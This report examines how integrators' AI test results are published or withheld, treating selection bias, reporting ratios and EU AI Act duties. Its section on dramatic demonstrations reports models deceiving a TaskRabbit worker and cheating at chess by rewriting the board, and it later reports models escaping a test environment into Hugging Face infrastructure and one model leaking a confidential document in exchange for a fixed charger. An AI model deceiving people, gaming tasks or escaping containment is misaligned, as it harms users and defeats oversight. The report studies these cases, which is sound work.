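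In this hypothetical example, 100 companies could have tested a model, and the model failed for 20% of those that did. Companies that found a failure never published it. The table shows what an outsider can infer when a company publishes nothing.

| Companies that tested | Successful testers that say so | Silent companies | Silent companies that found a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | All | 20 | 20 (100%) |
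| All 100 | A quarter | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| 10, identity unknown | All | 92 | 2 (2.2%) |
| 10, identity unknown | A quarter | 98 | 2 (2.0%) |

In the first row, a company's silence proves that it found a failure. In the third, the outsider starts with a 2% chance that any given company has found one, and silence raises it only to 2.2%. Even if everyone knows who tested, as in the second row, silence is only weak evidence of failure when most companies whose tests went well don't publish either. They often have no reason to, because an integrator doesn't sell the model and may prefer that its rivals not learn how well the model works.

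The argument fits developers better, since they sell the model and everybody knows they test it. If a developer leaves out a standard safety test that its competitors report, a buyer can reasonably suspect a poor result. But Wan and colleagues gave developers low transparency scores, which suggests that buyers don't punish silence enough to force disclosure.

Developers could make integrators' silence more informative by naming every company that tested a model before its release. Outsiders could then ask those not quoted in the release announcement what they had found. A missing quote wouldn't by itself show that a company had found a problem, since some would have ordinary reasons for staying out of the announcement, such as keeping a product secret.

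### Whether existing protections reach integrators

Independent researchers face some of the same legal risks as integrators. Several groups have proposed ways to protect them, mainly through a safe harbour, which is a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who test its models in good faith. Longpre and Appel would protect testers unless there is evidence that they broke the developer's published rules for research. Harrington and Vermeulen doubted that the safe harbours developers offered in 2024 were enough to stop legal risks from discouraging research. They also found that developers sometimes suspended researchers' accounts and that few offered an adequate way to appeal.

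Integrators don't fit easily into these schemes. Longpre and Appel define third-party research as work by people who have no contract with the developer, and integrators nearly always have one. They aren't quite second-party evaluators either, because the developer hasn't hired them to test anything. Harrington and Vermeulen limit "external researchers" to people who work on a non-profit basis or for a recognised public interest, which leaves out most companies. OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure policy defines good faith for people who find and report vulnerabilities. An integrator could perhaps qualify, but a model giving the wrong drug dose is not a vulnerability in the usual security sense.

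Even a safe harbour that covered integrators would not address their main worry. A bank that depends on a model probably fears slower support, a worse price or no invitation to the next early trial more than it fears a lawsuit. A useful promise would therefore have to cover commercial retaliation as well as legal action. Such a promise is difficult to enforce because a developer can have many legitimate reasons for choosing other companies for a trial. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has its own non-retaliation rule.

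An engineer may want to report a dangerous failure that their employer prefers to keep private. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who work on catastrophic risks, but only at the companies that develop the most advanced models, so it doesn't cover an engineer at the pharmacy chain. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws they learn of through their work, whoever employs them. A 2016 US law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law.

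These general laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and a company usually breaks no law when a model fails a test before launch. An employee would have a much stronger claim to protection if the pharmacy chain launched the assistant anyway and concealed the risk from a regulator, but by then patients might already have received wrong doses.

### Findings from companies with something to sell

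Developers sometimes have good reason to distrust a published finding. The tester may sell a competing product, as some integrators do. It may also sell a fix for the fault it reports, like SplxAI, the security firm that tested Grok 4.

A company's motive to exaggerate a failure matters less when other people can check the result. If the company publishes one alarming transcript without the settings or model version, readers have to rely on its honesty, so a strong motive to exaggerate makes the transcript weaker evidence. Its honesty hardly matters if it publishes the full input and model version and other people get the same failure, because they have then confirmed that the model can fail in that way.

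A company's motives can still make reproducible findings misleading, because they affect what it tests and which results it publishes. A firm might try 20 sets of questions on a rival's model and publish only the set with the worst results. Each failure would be real, but readers would overestimate how often the model fails. Anyone with access to the version of Grok 4 that SplxAI tested could check whether it complies with a particular harmful request. SplxAI's overall safety score for the model is easier to dispute, because it depends on which attacks the firm chose.

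Dismissing every finding from an interested party would leave very little evidence, because developers have a commercial interest in their own test results and integrators get free advertising when they praise a model at launch. Competitors may look harder for faults than neutral testers do. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results, including failures. The results were useful even though each company had an interest in finding weaknesses in the other's product.

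A reader who suspects a commercial motive should ask the company for all its test results, including the passes, and for the number of models and question sets it tried. If the company refuses without a good reason, such as protecting patients' privacy, readers should put little trust in its failure rates. The developer should still respond to any failure that others can reproduce.

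## How selection for striking failures distorts the record, and how to combine reports

A company that tries 20 sets of questions on a rival's model and publishes only the worst result misleads its readers. If 1,000 honest companies each run one fair test and only those with startling results publish them, readers get much the same picture as if one company had run 1,000 tests and published only the worst result. This is selection bias, in which published findings differ systematically from unpublished ones.

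### A model with 1,000 testers

Suppose 1,000 integrators test a model, and each one that finds a striking failure has a 30% chance of publishing it. An outsider wants to know whether 1% or 5% of integrators find such a failure. If the rate is 1%, each integrator has a 0.3% chance of finding and publishing a failure, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.997^1,000, or about 95%. If the rate is 5%, the chance is nearly 100%. The likelihood ratio for at least one published failure (its probability at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one) is therefore only about 1.05. An outsider who initially thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a 51% chance.

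Now suppose the outsider picks one integrator before any testing starts, and that integrator reports its result whatever it is. A failure is five times as probable at the higher rate, so a reported failure raises the outsider's probability of the higher rate from 50% to 83%. Even if this integrator's transcript matches the published one word for word, it is far more useful for judging how often testers run into the problem, though either transcript proves that the model can fail in this way.

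How much information a published failure loses depends on how many companies were looking.

| Integrators testing | Chance of a published failure if 1% meet one | Chance if 5% meet one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3% | 14% | 4.7 |
| 100 | 26% | 78% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 1.00 |

A published failure is fairly good evidence about a model's failure rate when the model is specialised and ten hospitals tried it, but almost no evidence when everybody uses the model.

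Counting published failures would be an improvement if outsiders knew how many companies tested a model and what share of failures were published, but they seldom do. With 1,000 testers and a 30% chance that a failure is published, they should expect about three published failures if 1% of testers found a failure and 15 if 5% did, which are easy to tell apart. But at the same 30% chance, 15 published failures could also come from 5,000 testers of whom 1% found a failure. If only 10% of failures are published, they could come from 300 testers of whom half found one.

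Raw counts can even rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose 1,000 firms test model A and 5% of them find a striking failure, while 100 firms test model B and 20% of them find one. That makes 50 failures for model A and 20 for model B. If 30% of each model's failures become public, model A will have 15 published failures and model B will have six, even though a firm that tests model B is four times as likely to find a failure. Comparing raw counts will therefore tend to make popular models look worse than obscure ones.

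The chance of publication also varies with the type of failure. Suppose integrators find 200 failures in a model, of which 10 are striking and 190 are dull, such as slightly wrong opening hours. If 30% of the striking failures and 1% of the dull ones become public, readers will see three striking failures and about two dull ones, so striking failures will make up about 60% of what they read but only 5% of what integrators found. The press can select further, as it did when it focused its headlines about Nabla on one exchange from six tasks.

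Striking failures are not always severe. A chatbot that swears at a customer does little harm, but it makes a better headline than a wrong drug dose in a plausible sentence, which can kill a child. The public record may therefore include too many striking failures and too few dangerous ones.

### Selective publication in medicine

Nobody has the full set of integrators' test results, so nobody can measure how much the public record differs from it. In medicine, a full set of trial results does exist for some drugs, because a company seeking approval for a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not it publishes them in a journal.

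In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients, to what medical journals published. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, meaning that the drug had worked, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that Turner and colleagues thought conveyed a positive outcome, and three were published with results that agreed with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published results also made the drugs look 32% more effective, on average, than the full set did.

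*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* looked at 105 trials, including the original 74, and found ten negative trials that were published as positive. Their articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched the trial's main measure with a secondary one. Another five negative trials had abstracts that concluded the treatment worked. An integrator could distort the record in a similar way, without intending to deceive, by deciding what counts as a failure after reading the outputs.

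Selective publication also distorts the record in AI research. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, but 79% of those claims rested on a comparison with a weak baseline. The reviewers concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning performs worse.

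In all these cases the unflattering results are missing, as they are from a developer's launch announcement, which quotes satisfied customers. News about integrators' tests is biased the other way, because a failure makes a better story than a pass. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. A reader who averages five glowing quotes and five alarming transcripts still doesn't know how the model performs for a typical integrator, because the average reflects how people selected the examples.

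### The dispute over dramatic demonstrations

AI safety researchers have argued about the same problem in their own work. Some of their best-known results are transcripts in which a model lies, blackmails somebody or resists being switched off. They call much of this behavior "scheming", which means that a model covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. The ape researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as a chimp called Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But nobody had worked out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every interaction between another chimp, Nim, and his trainers. He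 found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, and funders withdrew after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdote in work on scheming. Their main example comes from OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which described the model deceiving a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep bots out. People who retell the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model couldn't. Neither the prompts nor the transcript is public, so outsiders can't tell whether the researcher also hinted that the model should lie.

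They also discuss a study of models playing chess against a strong program, in which the researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 "often" cheated. The o3 model tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as "often", and R1 did so in 8%. A single transcript of cheating from each model would not have shown this difference.

### One vivid transcript and thirty scored runs

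A robot test from October 2025 shows how a vivid transcript can draw more attention than the results. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) put language models in charge of a small wheeled robot and tested them on the steps of fetching butter in an office. The researchers work for Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI, and like an integrator, they built on models that other companies had trained. They scored six models on six tasks, with five runs of each. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of its runs, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%.

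The transcript that became famous came from early development, not from those runs. The robot's battery was running down and its charging dock had stopped working. Claude Sonnet 3.5, which was controlling the robot and was not among the six scored models, kept receiving the instruction to dock. It began producing pages of mock error messages, song lyrics and therapy notes, including a line saying that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos". Sharrock and colleagues could not reproduce the behaviour in newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt, but produced nothing like the original monologue.

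Tom's Hardware called the model that broke down "state-of-the-art." Tangermann's *Researchers "Embodied" an LLM Into a Robot Vacuum* led with the "existential crisis" and gave the scores further down, where it misreported the best model's 40% as the robot's average. Neither writer invented anything about the transcript. But a reader would probably conclude that current models tend to break down under stress, when the researchers had looked for this and did not find it.

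The paper also includes observations that matter more for safety, none of which appear in Tangermann's article. Models drove the robot down stairs, in some cases because they had not understood that it had wheels. In one case the model was trying to take a closer photograph of the stairs to warn people about them. The testers also staged a low battery and offered to fix the charger in exchange for a picture of a confidential document on a laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the picture, possibly without understanding that the document was confidential. GPT-5 refused to send a picture but told them where the laptop was.

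Scores can also mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 12 of 30 runs and Claude Opus 4.1 in 11, which is no evidence that Gemini is better. Claude's largest lead over Gemini was on the route-planning task, where it scored 60%, but Sharrock and colleagues attributed that result to luck because the robot had drifted round a corner after repeated failures. They knew this only from reading the logs. Reading scores and transcripts together can correct mistaken impressions that either gives alone.

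### The case for hunting rare failures

The main defence of dramatic demonstrations is that safety work has to find rare, severe failures, and ordinary statistics are bad at finding them. A single case can refute the claim that a model never encourages suicide, even without a control group or failure rate, and a test of typical behaviour would probably have missed that case.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, provide strong evidence for this view. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, with no jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer gave harmful help for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a temperature of 1.0, at least one answer gave harmful help for 74% of the requests. Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. More sampling also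 changed the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but less safe after about 1,000 answers per request.

Summerfield and colleagues agree that anecdotes are useful for pointing out what could go wrong, but say that a failure nobody has replicated may be a random slip. They compare it to a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Spectators can't tell whether the player is cheating or mistaken until they see whether it keeps happening. They also reject the argument that catastrophic risks justify a lower standard of evidence, because researchers who judge evidence by how much is at stake can convince each other of claims the evidence doesn't support.

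They are right about what people should believe, but the stakes can still affect what people should do. A hospital that sees one fatal dose in a trial can suspend the trial that afternoon, even if it thinks the fault is probably rare. It can do this without lowering its standard of evidence, because a small chance of killing someone is enough reason to stop and investigate. The demonstrations can also be a reason to investigate, but they mislead when someone presents them as an estimate of how often the failure happens.

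The results from Angell and colleagues support both sides. They show that small tests miss real failures, and also that one harmful transcript does little to distinguish between models, since all five models produced some. What distinguishes them is how often they fail, and researchers can now estimate very low rates without millions of trials. Angell and colleagues do so by importance sampling:

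1. Alter the model's internal activity to make a version that gives harmful answers much more often.
2. Draw answers from the altered version and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight, equal to its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one.
4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers drawn.

If the altered version gives 250 harmful answers out of 500, and each of these was 5,000 times less probable in the original model, the estimated rate for the original is 250 ÷ 5,000 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Catching such a failure by ordinary sampling would take tens of thousands of answers. The method needs access to the model's inner workings, which an integrator using a closed model doesn't have. But the integrator can find the request that triggers the failure, and the developer can then estimate how rare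 the failure is. A rate for one request is not enough, because Angell and colleagues found that an innocent rewording could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues forecast failures that have not yet appeared. They measure how close each test question comes to producing the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the ten closest. In tests of misuse, they used 900 questions to predict the worst case among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is a wide margin, and the forecasts assume that future questions resemble those in the test.

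### Removing duplicates and weighting reports

Anyone who combines reports has to work out how many separate tests they describe. Nabla's single trial of GPT-3 led to articles in at least four outlets and an entry in an incident database. Later accounts of the General Services Administration's report on Grok relied on the one in The Wall Street Journal, so a search would turn up several sources for one finding. In a more extreme example from medicine, one antidepressant trial appeared in 44 separate publications that combined the results of several trials, and another appeared in 36, according to *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*.

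The usual remedy for duplicate reports is to merge those that match on details such as the model version, the date and the input. This assumes that similar reports are copies, which is fairly safe for two accounts of the same patient but not for reports of AI failures. If a hospital and a pharmacy independently find that a model misreads dosing tables, their reports will look alike, but the second is a replication, and merging them would discard that especially valuable evidence. Each report therefore needs to identify the original test, so that whoever keeps the record can link replications and merge only reports of the same test.

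The research on pooled antidepressant trials also shows that combining results can hide failures. Of the trials without positive results, 41% appeared only in pooled publications, and most trials published this way never had their individual results on the original question reported. A combined record of AI failures should therefore show every test's result alongside the total.

How much attention a report deserves also depends on whether the failure recurs, how much harm it could do, and whether people use the model as the tester did. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes reproducibility and severity among its measures of an automatic testing system, along with novelty and an expert check for false alarms. Novelty is useful for judging a tool meant to find new faults, but it is a poor basis for weighting reports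 in a safety record, because a fault that still occurs is no less dangerous for being already known.

Multiplying a report's scores on each criterion can rank a serious failure below a trivial one, because a single zero makes the total zero. Consider three hypothetical reports about one model. In the first, the model misreads a dosing table in 24 of 200 questions. In the second, it writes a rude poem about its owner whenever somebody asks. In the third, it encourages a mock patient to commit suicide, and the report includes a complete log, but the developer can't reproduce the failure in 20 attempts. Multiplication gives the suicide report a score of zero and puts it below the poem. Yet 20 attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would have only a 0.2% chance of recurring in 20.

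Multiplying the scores assumes that a low score on one criterion should cancel a high score on another, which is wrong for the rare, severe cases that safety work exists to find. Reproducibility should instead determine how much more testing a report needs, and severity should determine how soon that testing happens. Relevance matters mainly for deciding which integrators to warn. People should grade severity from a plain description of the harm before they read the transcript, because a vivid transcript can affect their judgement.

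### Reporting ratios

Drug regulators have dealt with unreliable reports for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but nobody knows how many other people took the drug without trouble. The FDA warns that these reports cannot establish how often a side effect occurs, and that publicity can affect how many are submitted. Regulators therefore check whether reports about a drug mention a side effect unusually often compared with reports about other drugs, which they can do without knowing how many people took the drug.

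The standard measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) developed with reports from Britain's Yellow Card scheme in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. It is the proportion of one drug's reports that mention a given side effect, divided by the same proportion for all other drugs combined (*Multivariate generalized mixed-effects models for screening multiple adverse drug reactions*).

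It might work like this for AI. A database holds 200 reports about model A, including 30 about wrong drug doses, and 800 reports about other models, including 40 about wrong drug doses.

*proportional reporting ratio = (30 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 800) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3*

The 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 4.7. In one study by the European Medicines Agency (EMA), a ratio counted as a signal if the lower end of this interval was above 1 and there were at least three reports. Model A would easily meet both conditions. The agency calls such a result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Because the ratio compares only reports, it does not mean that model A gives wrong doses three times as often as other models.

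Treating a high share of one kind of failure among a model's reports as a sign of a fault in the model assumes that people use and report on all the models in roughly the same way. This assumption can be wrong in several ways, especially in small AI databases. For example, if pharmacies prefer model A, more of its reports will concern doses even if it is the most accurate model on the market.

Publicity can have the same effect. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in children, describes "notoriety bias", in which attention from the press or regulators prompts more reports of a problem people already know about. Suppose a newspaper story about model A and doses prompted 20 of the 30 reports. Without them, the ratio would be 10 out of 180 (5.6%) against 5%, or 1.1, and there would be no signal.

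Reports about other models can also hide a real signal. Suppose one of those models has a notorious dosing fault that brings in another 120 reports. The comparison group now has 160 dose reports out of 920, or about 17%, and model A's ratio falls from 3 to 0.9, although nothing about model A has changed. Drug-safety researchers call this masking. The usual check is to repeat the calculation with a different comparison group. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* did this because one drug, methylphenidate, accounted for 51% of the reports in its group. The study notes that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mostly affects rarely reported events. It could be more common in a new database of AI failures, which would be small and have few reports of most kinds of failure.

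Despite these faults, the ratio is an easy way to decide what to test next. A developer that sees a ratio of 3 for doses can run a few hundred dosing questions on its own model and a rival's, and find out in a day whether its model gets doses wrong more often, which it can't learn from the reports.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

Capture–recapture can estimate how many flaws nobody has found yet. Biologists use it to count fish by catching some, marking them, putting them back, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use two teams of testers in a similar way. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a team reviewing code finds security flaws and leaves them unfixed to see whether the quality-assurance team also finds them. The resulting estimate is called the Lincoln index.

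Suppose two integrators test the same version of a model. One finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and five flaws are on both lists. The second integrator found a quarter of the flaws that the first found. If it also found a quarter of all the flaws in the model, the model has 60 flaws.

*estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 5 = 60*

The two lists contain 30 different flaws, so about 30 remain undiscovered. The estimate is rough because the lists share so few flaws. One more shared flaw would lower the estimated total to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75.

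The method assumes that integrators work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Striking failures violate the second assumption. Suppose a model has 10 conspicuous flaws, each of which an integrator finds 80% of the time, and 140 obscure ones, each found 5% of the time. Each integrator would find about 15 flaws, and any two would have six or seven in common, nearly all of them conspicuous. The formula would then give an estimate of about 33 flaws, when the model has 150. Such an underestimate is dangerous because it makes testing look nearly finished.

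The estimate can also be too high. A hospital and a law firm might find few of the same flaws only because they ask the model different questions. The integrators must also work independently, which they don't if one has read the other's report, and they must agree on whether ten jailbreaks that use the same trick count as ten flaws or one. The model must stay the same during testing, but many AI models change every few months. *Vulnerability Forecasting* points out that the index may be of little use if developers change the code quickly, because they add new flaws while the testers are still counting the old ones.

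Capture–recapture is therefore best suited to a planned exercise in which two teams test one fixed version of a model for one kind of use, without seeing each other's results. Applied to published failures, it would greatly underestimate the total number of flaws, because striking flaws are more likely to be published and both teams are likely to find them.

### Better records

Most of these distortions come from missing information that somebody has. The denominator is the easiest to supply, because an integrator that reports a failure almost always knows, or could have recorded, how many questions it asked. The number of integrators that tested the model is harder to obtain, because a developer knows who has access but not who ran tests. A rough figure would still help, since the selection model's estimates differ greatly between 10 and 1,000 testers but little between 1,000 and 1,200.

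Registering a test before running it prevents testers from dropping results they don't like. The integrator would file a short note with the date, the model version, the number of questions and what will count as a failure. The note could stay sealed until the product launches, to avoid informing competitors. Psychology journals have tried a strong form of this, in which they agree to publish a study before anyone knows the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a comparison in which 96% of 152 ordinary papers reported positive results, against 44% of 71 papers accepted in advance. Researchers may choose the new format for their riskier ideas, but that would probably explain only part of the gap.

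Registration has been tested under less ideal conditions in medicine, where the rules on registering clinical trials became much stricter from 2005. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had reported 47% of the negative trials accurately, up from 11% for the older drugs, and the exaggeration of the drugs' effect had halved. The update lists a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published in journals, although two negative trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, were reported with significant results. Of the eight trials without a number, six were negative and unpublished. The trials without a number may have been older, so registration may not fully explain the difference. Registration also didn't prevent the change in the two desvenlafaxine trials' results, so somebody still has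 to compare the published result with the original plan.

Random transcripts help readers judge what a model normally does. An integrator that publishes its three worst conversations could add 20 that a computer picked at random, and label each group. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers for similar random samples. Readers can use the random conversations to check whether the grading was fair and whether the alarming conversations began in an ordinary way. Terrace's recordings of Nim were useful for the same reason, since they included the hours in which nothing impressive happened. The worst cases are still needed, because if a model fails in 1% of conversations, 20 random ones will contain no failure 82% of the time.

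Reports of clean tests are the hardest to get, because they bring an integrator no attention and may help its rivals. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that policymakers can't understand the limits of AI unless researchers publish their unsuccessful results too, and suggests funding conference workshops to reward them for it. That might work for academics, but an integrator has little use for a workshop paper. A one-line form would suit it better, listing the model version, use, number of trials and number of failures, even when there are none.

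Only a random sample of integrators would need to fill it in. Suppose somebody picks 50 of the 1,000 integrators at random before they test, and all 50 report what they find. If three of them report a failure, that result would be about 18 times as probable if 5% of all integrators meet a failure as if 1% do. A single published failure from the whole 1,000, with no reports from the rest, would be only 1.05 times as probable.

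## What AI law asks integrators and developers to report

The EU's AI Act and the main American state laws on AI require some companies to report some events, but none of them requires a random sample of integrators to report their test results. The pharmacy chain, for example, found before launch that model A treated a daily total as a single dose in 24 of 200 questions. Depending on the law, the chain or the model's developer might have to report this finding or might be free to report it, or the law might not cover it.

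### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's reporting duties depend on the term "serious incident". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the changes of July 2026. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
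- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The wrong doses in the pharmacy chain's test led to none of these, because no child received them. A breach of rights can count even if nobody is injured. For example, it could be a serious incident if a recruitment tool rejected real applicants because of their ethnicity, but not if it rejected invented applicants in a test, since nobody's rights were at stake.

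Most pre-launch testing is outside the Act because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it reaches the market or enters service. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which means temporarily trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. If the pharmacy chain let ten branches use the assistant with real patients, and a child came to serious harm, the chain could not rely on the exclusion. Article 60 requires anyone who runs such a trial of a high-risk system to report any serious incident that occurs during it.

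A product and the model inside it often reach the market at different times. The chain has not launched its assistant, but model A has been on sale for months. So the exclusion probably covers the chain's tests but does not free the developer from its own duties for the model.

Lawyers are already arguing about how far the Act covers testing, after accidents at AI developers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Google and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *The EU AI Act Mandates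 AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that developers may not have to report future ones. If it is unclear whether tests that affected real companies count as serious incidents, a dosing test that affected nobody is unlikely to count.

### Who has to report a serious incident

Article 73 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that the provider of such a system must promptly tell the national market surveillance authority, which checks product safety, about serious incidents arising from the system's use. A company that sells a product under its own name is normally the provider, even if another company trained the model, so Article 73 is the reporting duty most likely to apply to integrators.

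Few if any integrators have to comply with Article 73 yet. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, left Article 73 unchanged but postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, and therefore which systems Article 73 covers. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under certain EU safety laws.

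Systems already on the market on those dates come under the Act's high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that launches a recruitment tool in mid-2027 and never redesigns it may therefore never have to report an incident under Article 73.

The amendments also send reports to different bodies. A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system will usually report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. An integrator using the same model will report to a national authority. If the model causes similar harm in its developer's own product and in integrators' products in three countries, four bodies could receive the first reports. The AI Office has to pass its reports on to a national authority, but someone will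 still have to notice that all the reports concern the same model.

The Commission describes Article 73 as a way to detect risks early, but the duty to report starts only after harm has occurred. A duty to report every test failure would overwhelm the authorities, because integrators run huge numbers of tests and most failures are trivial or easy to fix. It might also lead companies to test less so that they have fewer failures to report. Without such a duty, though, a model could give wrong doses in five companies' tests, and the authorities might not learn of it until a sixth company's product hurt someone.

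Article 55 sets out the developer's own duty for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm across the EU. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the requirement to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The omnibus did not postpone this duty. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it has applied since August 2025 to models that reached the market from then on, and developers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

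Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident, so model A's developer would not have to report the chain's finding either. If the chain launched the assistant and a child died of an overdose, the developer would have to report the death once it learned that its model was involved.

The Act does more to move information from developers to integrators than from integrators to developers. Under the amended Article 25, if a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell that company about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the provider had clearly ruled out that kind of change. A company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. These rules have been postponed until the end of 2027 or later. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act's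 rule on vulnerable components, they don't oblige an integrator to tell the developer about a failed test. Still, if integrators volunteered their findings, some would become known failure modes that the original provider would have to pass on to others.

### The complaints channel for integrators

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July, invites integrators that build on a general-purpose model to report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55 by the model's provider. The right to complain comes from Article 89(2), which is broader than the channel. As reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89*, it lets downstream providers allege "an infringement of this Regulation", which includes articles other than those three.

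An integrator can allege that a developer has failed to:

- keep proper technical documentation or give integrators the information they need
- have a copyright policy or publish a summary of its training data
- evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents or keep the model secure, if it is one of the most advanced models

The complaint must name a contact point at the developer, describe the facts, identify the provisions involved and explain why the integrator thinks the developer broke them. The integrator must also show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and the Commission encourages it to attach evidence. The complaint can be in any official EU language.

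The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones. Even if the Commission never names the complainant, a developer might work out who complained, especially if only a few of its customers use the model to read dosing tables. An engineer at an integrator who wanted to stay anonymous might be able to use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which is open to eligible people with professional links to providers or deployers (organisations that use AI systems). That tool is also for reporting possible violations of the Act.

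A dangerous output is not in itself a violation, because Articles 53 to 55 govern how a developer documents, tests and manages its model, not whether every answer is correct. A developer could do all of this well and still sell a model that sometimes gives the wrong dose.

The chain's finding could still support a complaint under Article 53, which requires the developer to give integrators information about the model's capabilities and limitations. If the developer's own tests had shown that the new version of model A misread daily totals, and the developer left this out of its documentation, the chain could allege a breach and attach its 200 questions and answers. But an integrator seldom knows what the developer's tests showed, so it would have to give the Commission enough reason to find out. The Commission can do so by requesting documents or access to the model.

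The AI Office also has a general complaint tool, but it is no better suited to test failures. According to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, the tool covers only suspected breaches by providers or deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises.

No integrator's complaint seems to have become public. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, published on 2 December 2026, reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The article mentions the new complaint channel but does not link the requests to any complaint. Since complaints are confidential, some integrators may have used the channel without others knowing. Wilson Sonsini notes that the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so even a successful complaint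 might lead only to a private conversation between the regulator and the developer.

### When a finding matters under the Code of Practice

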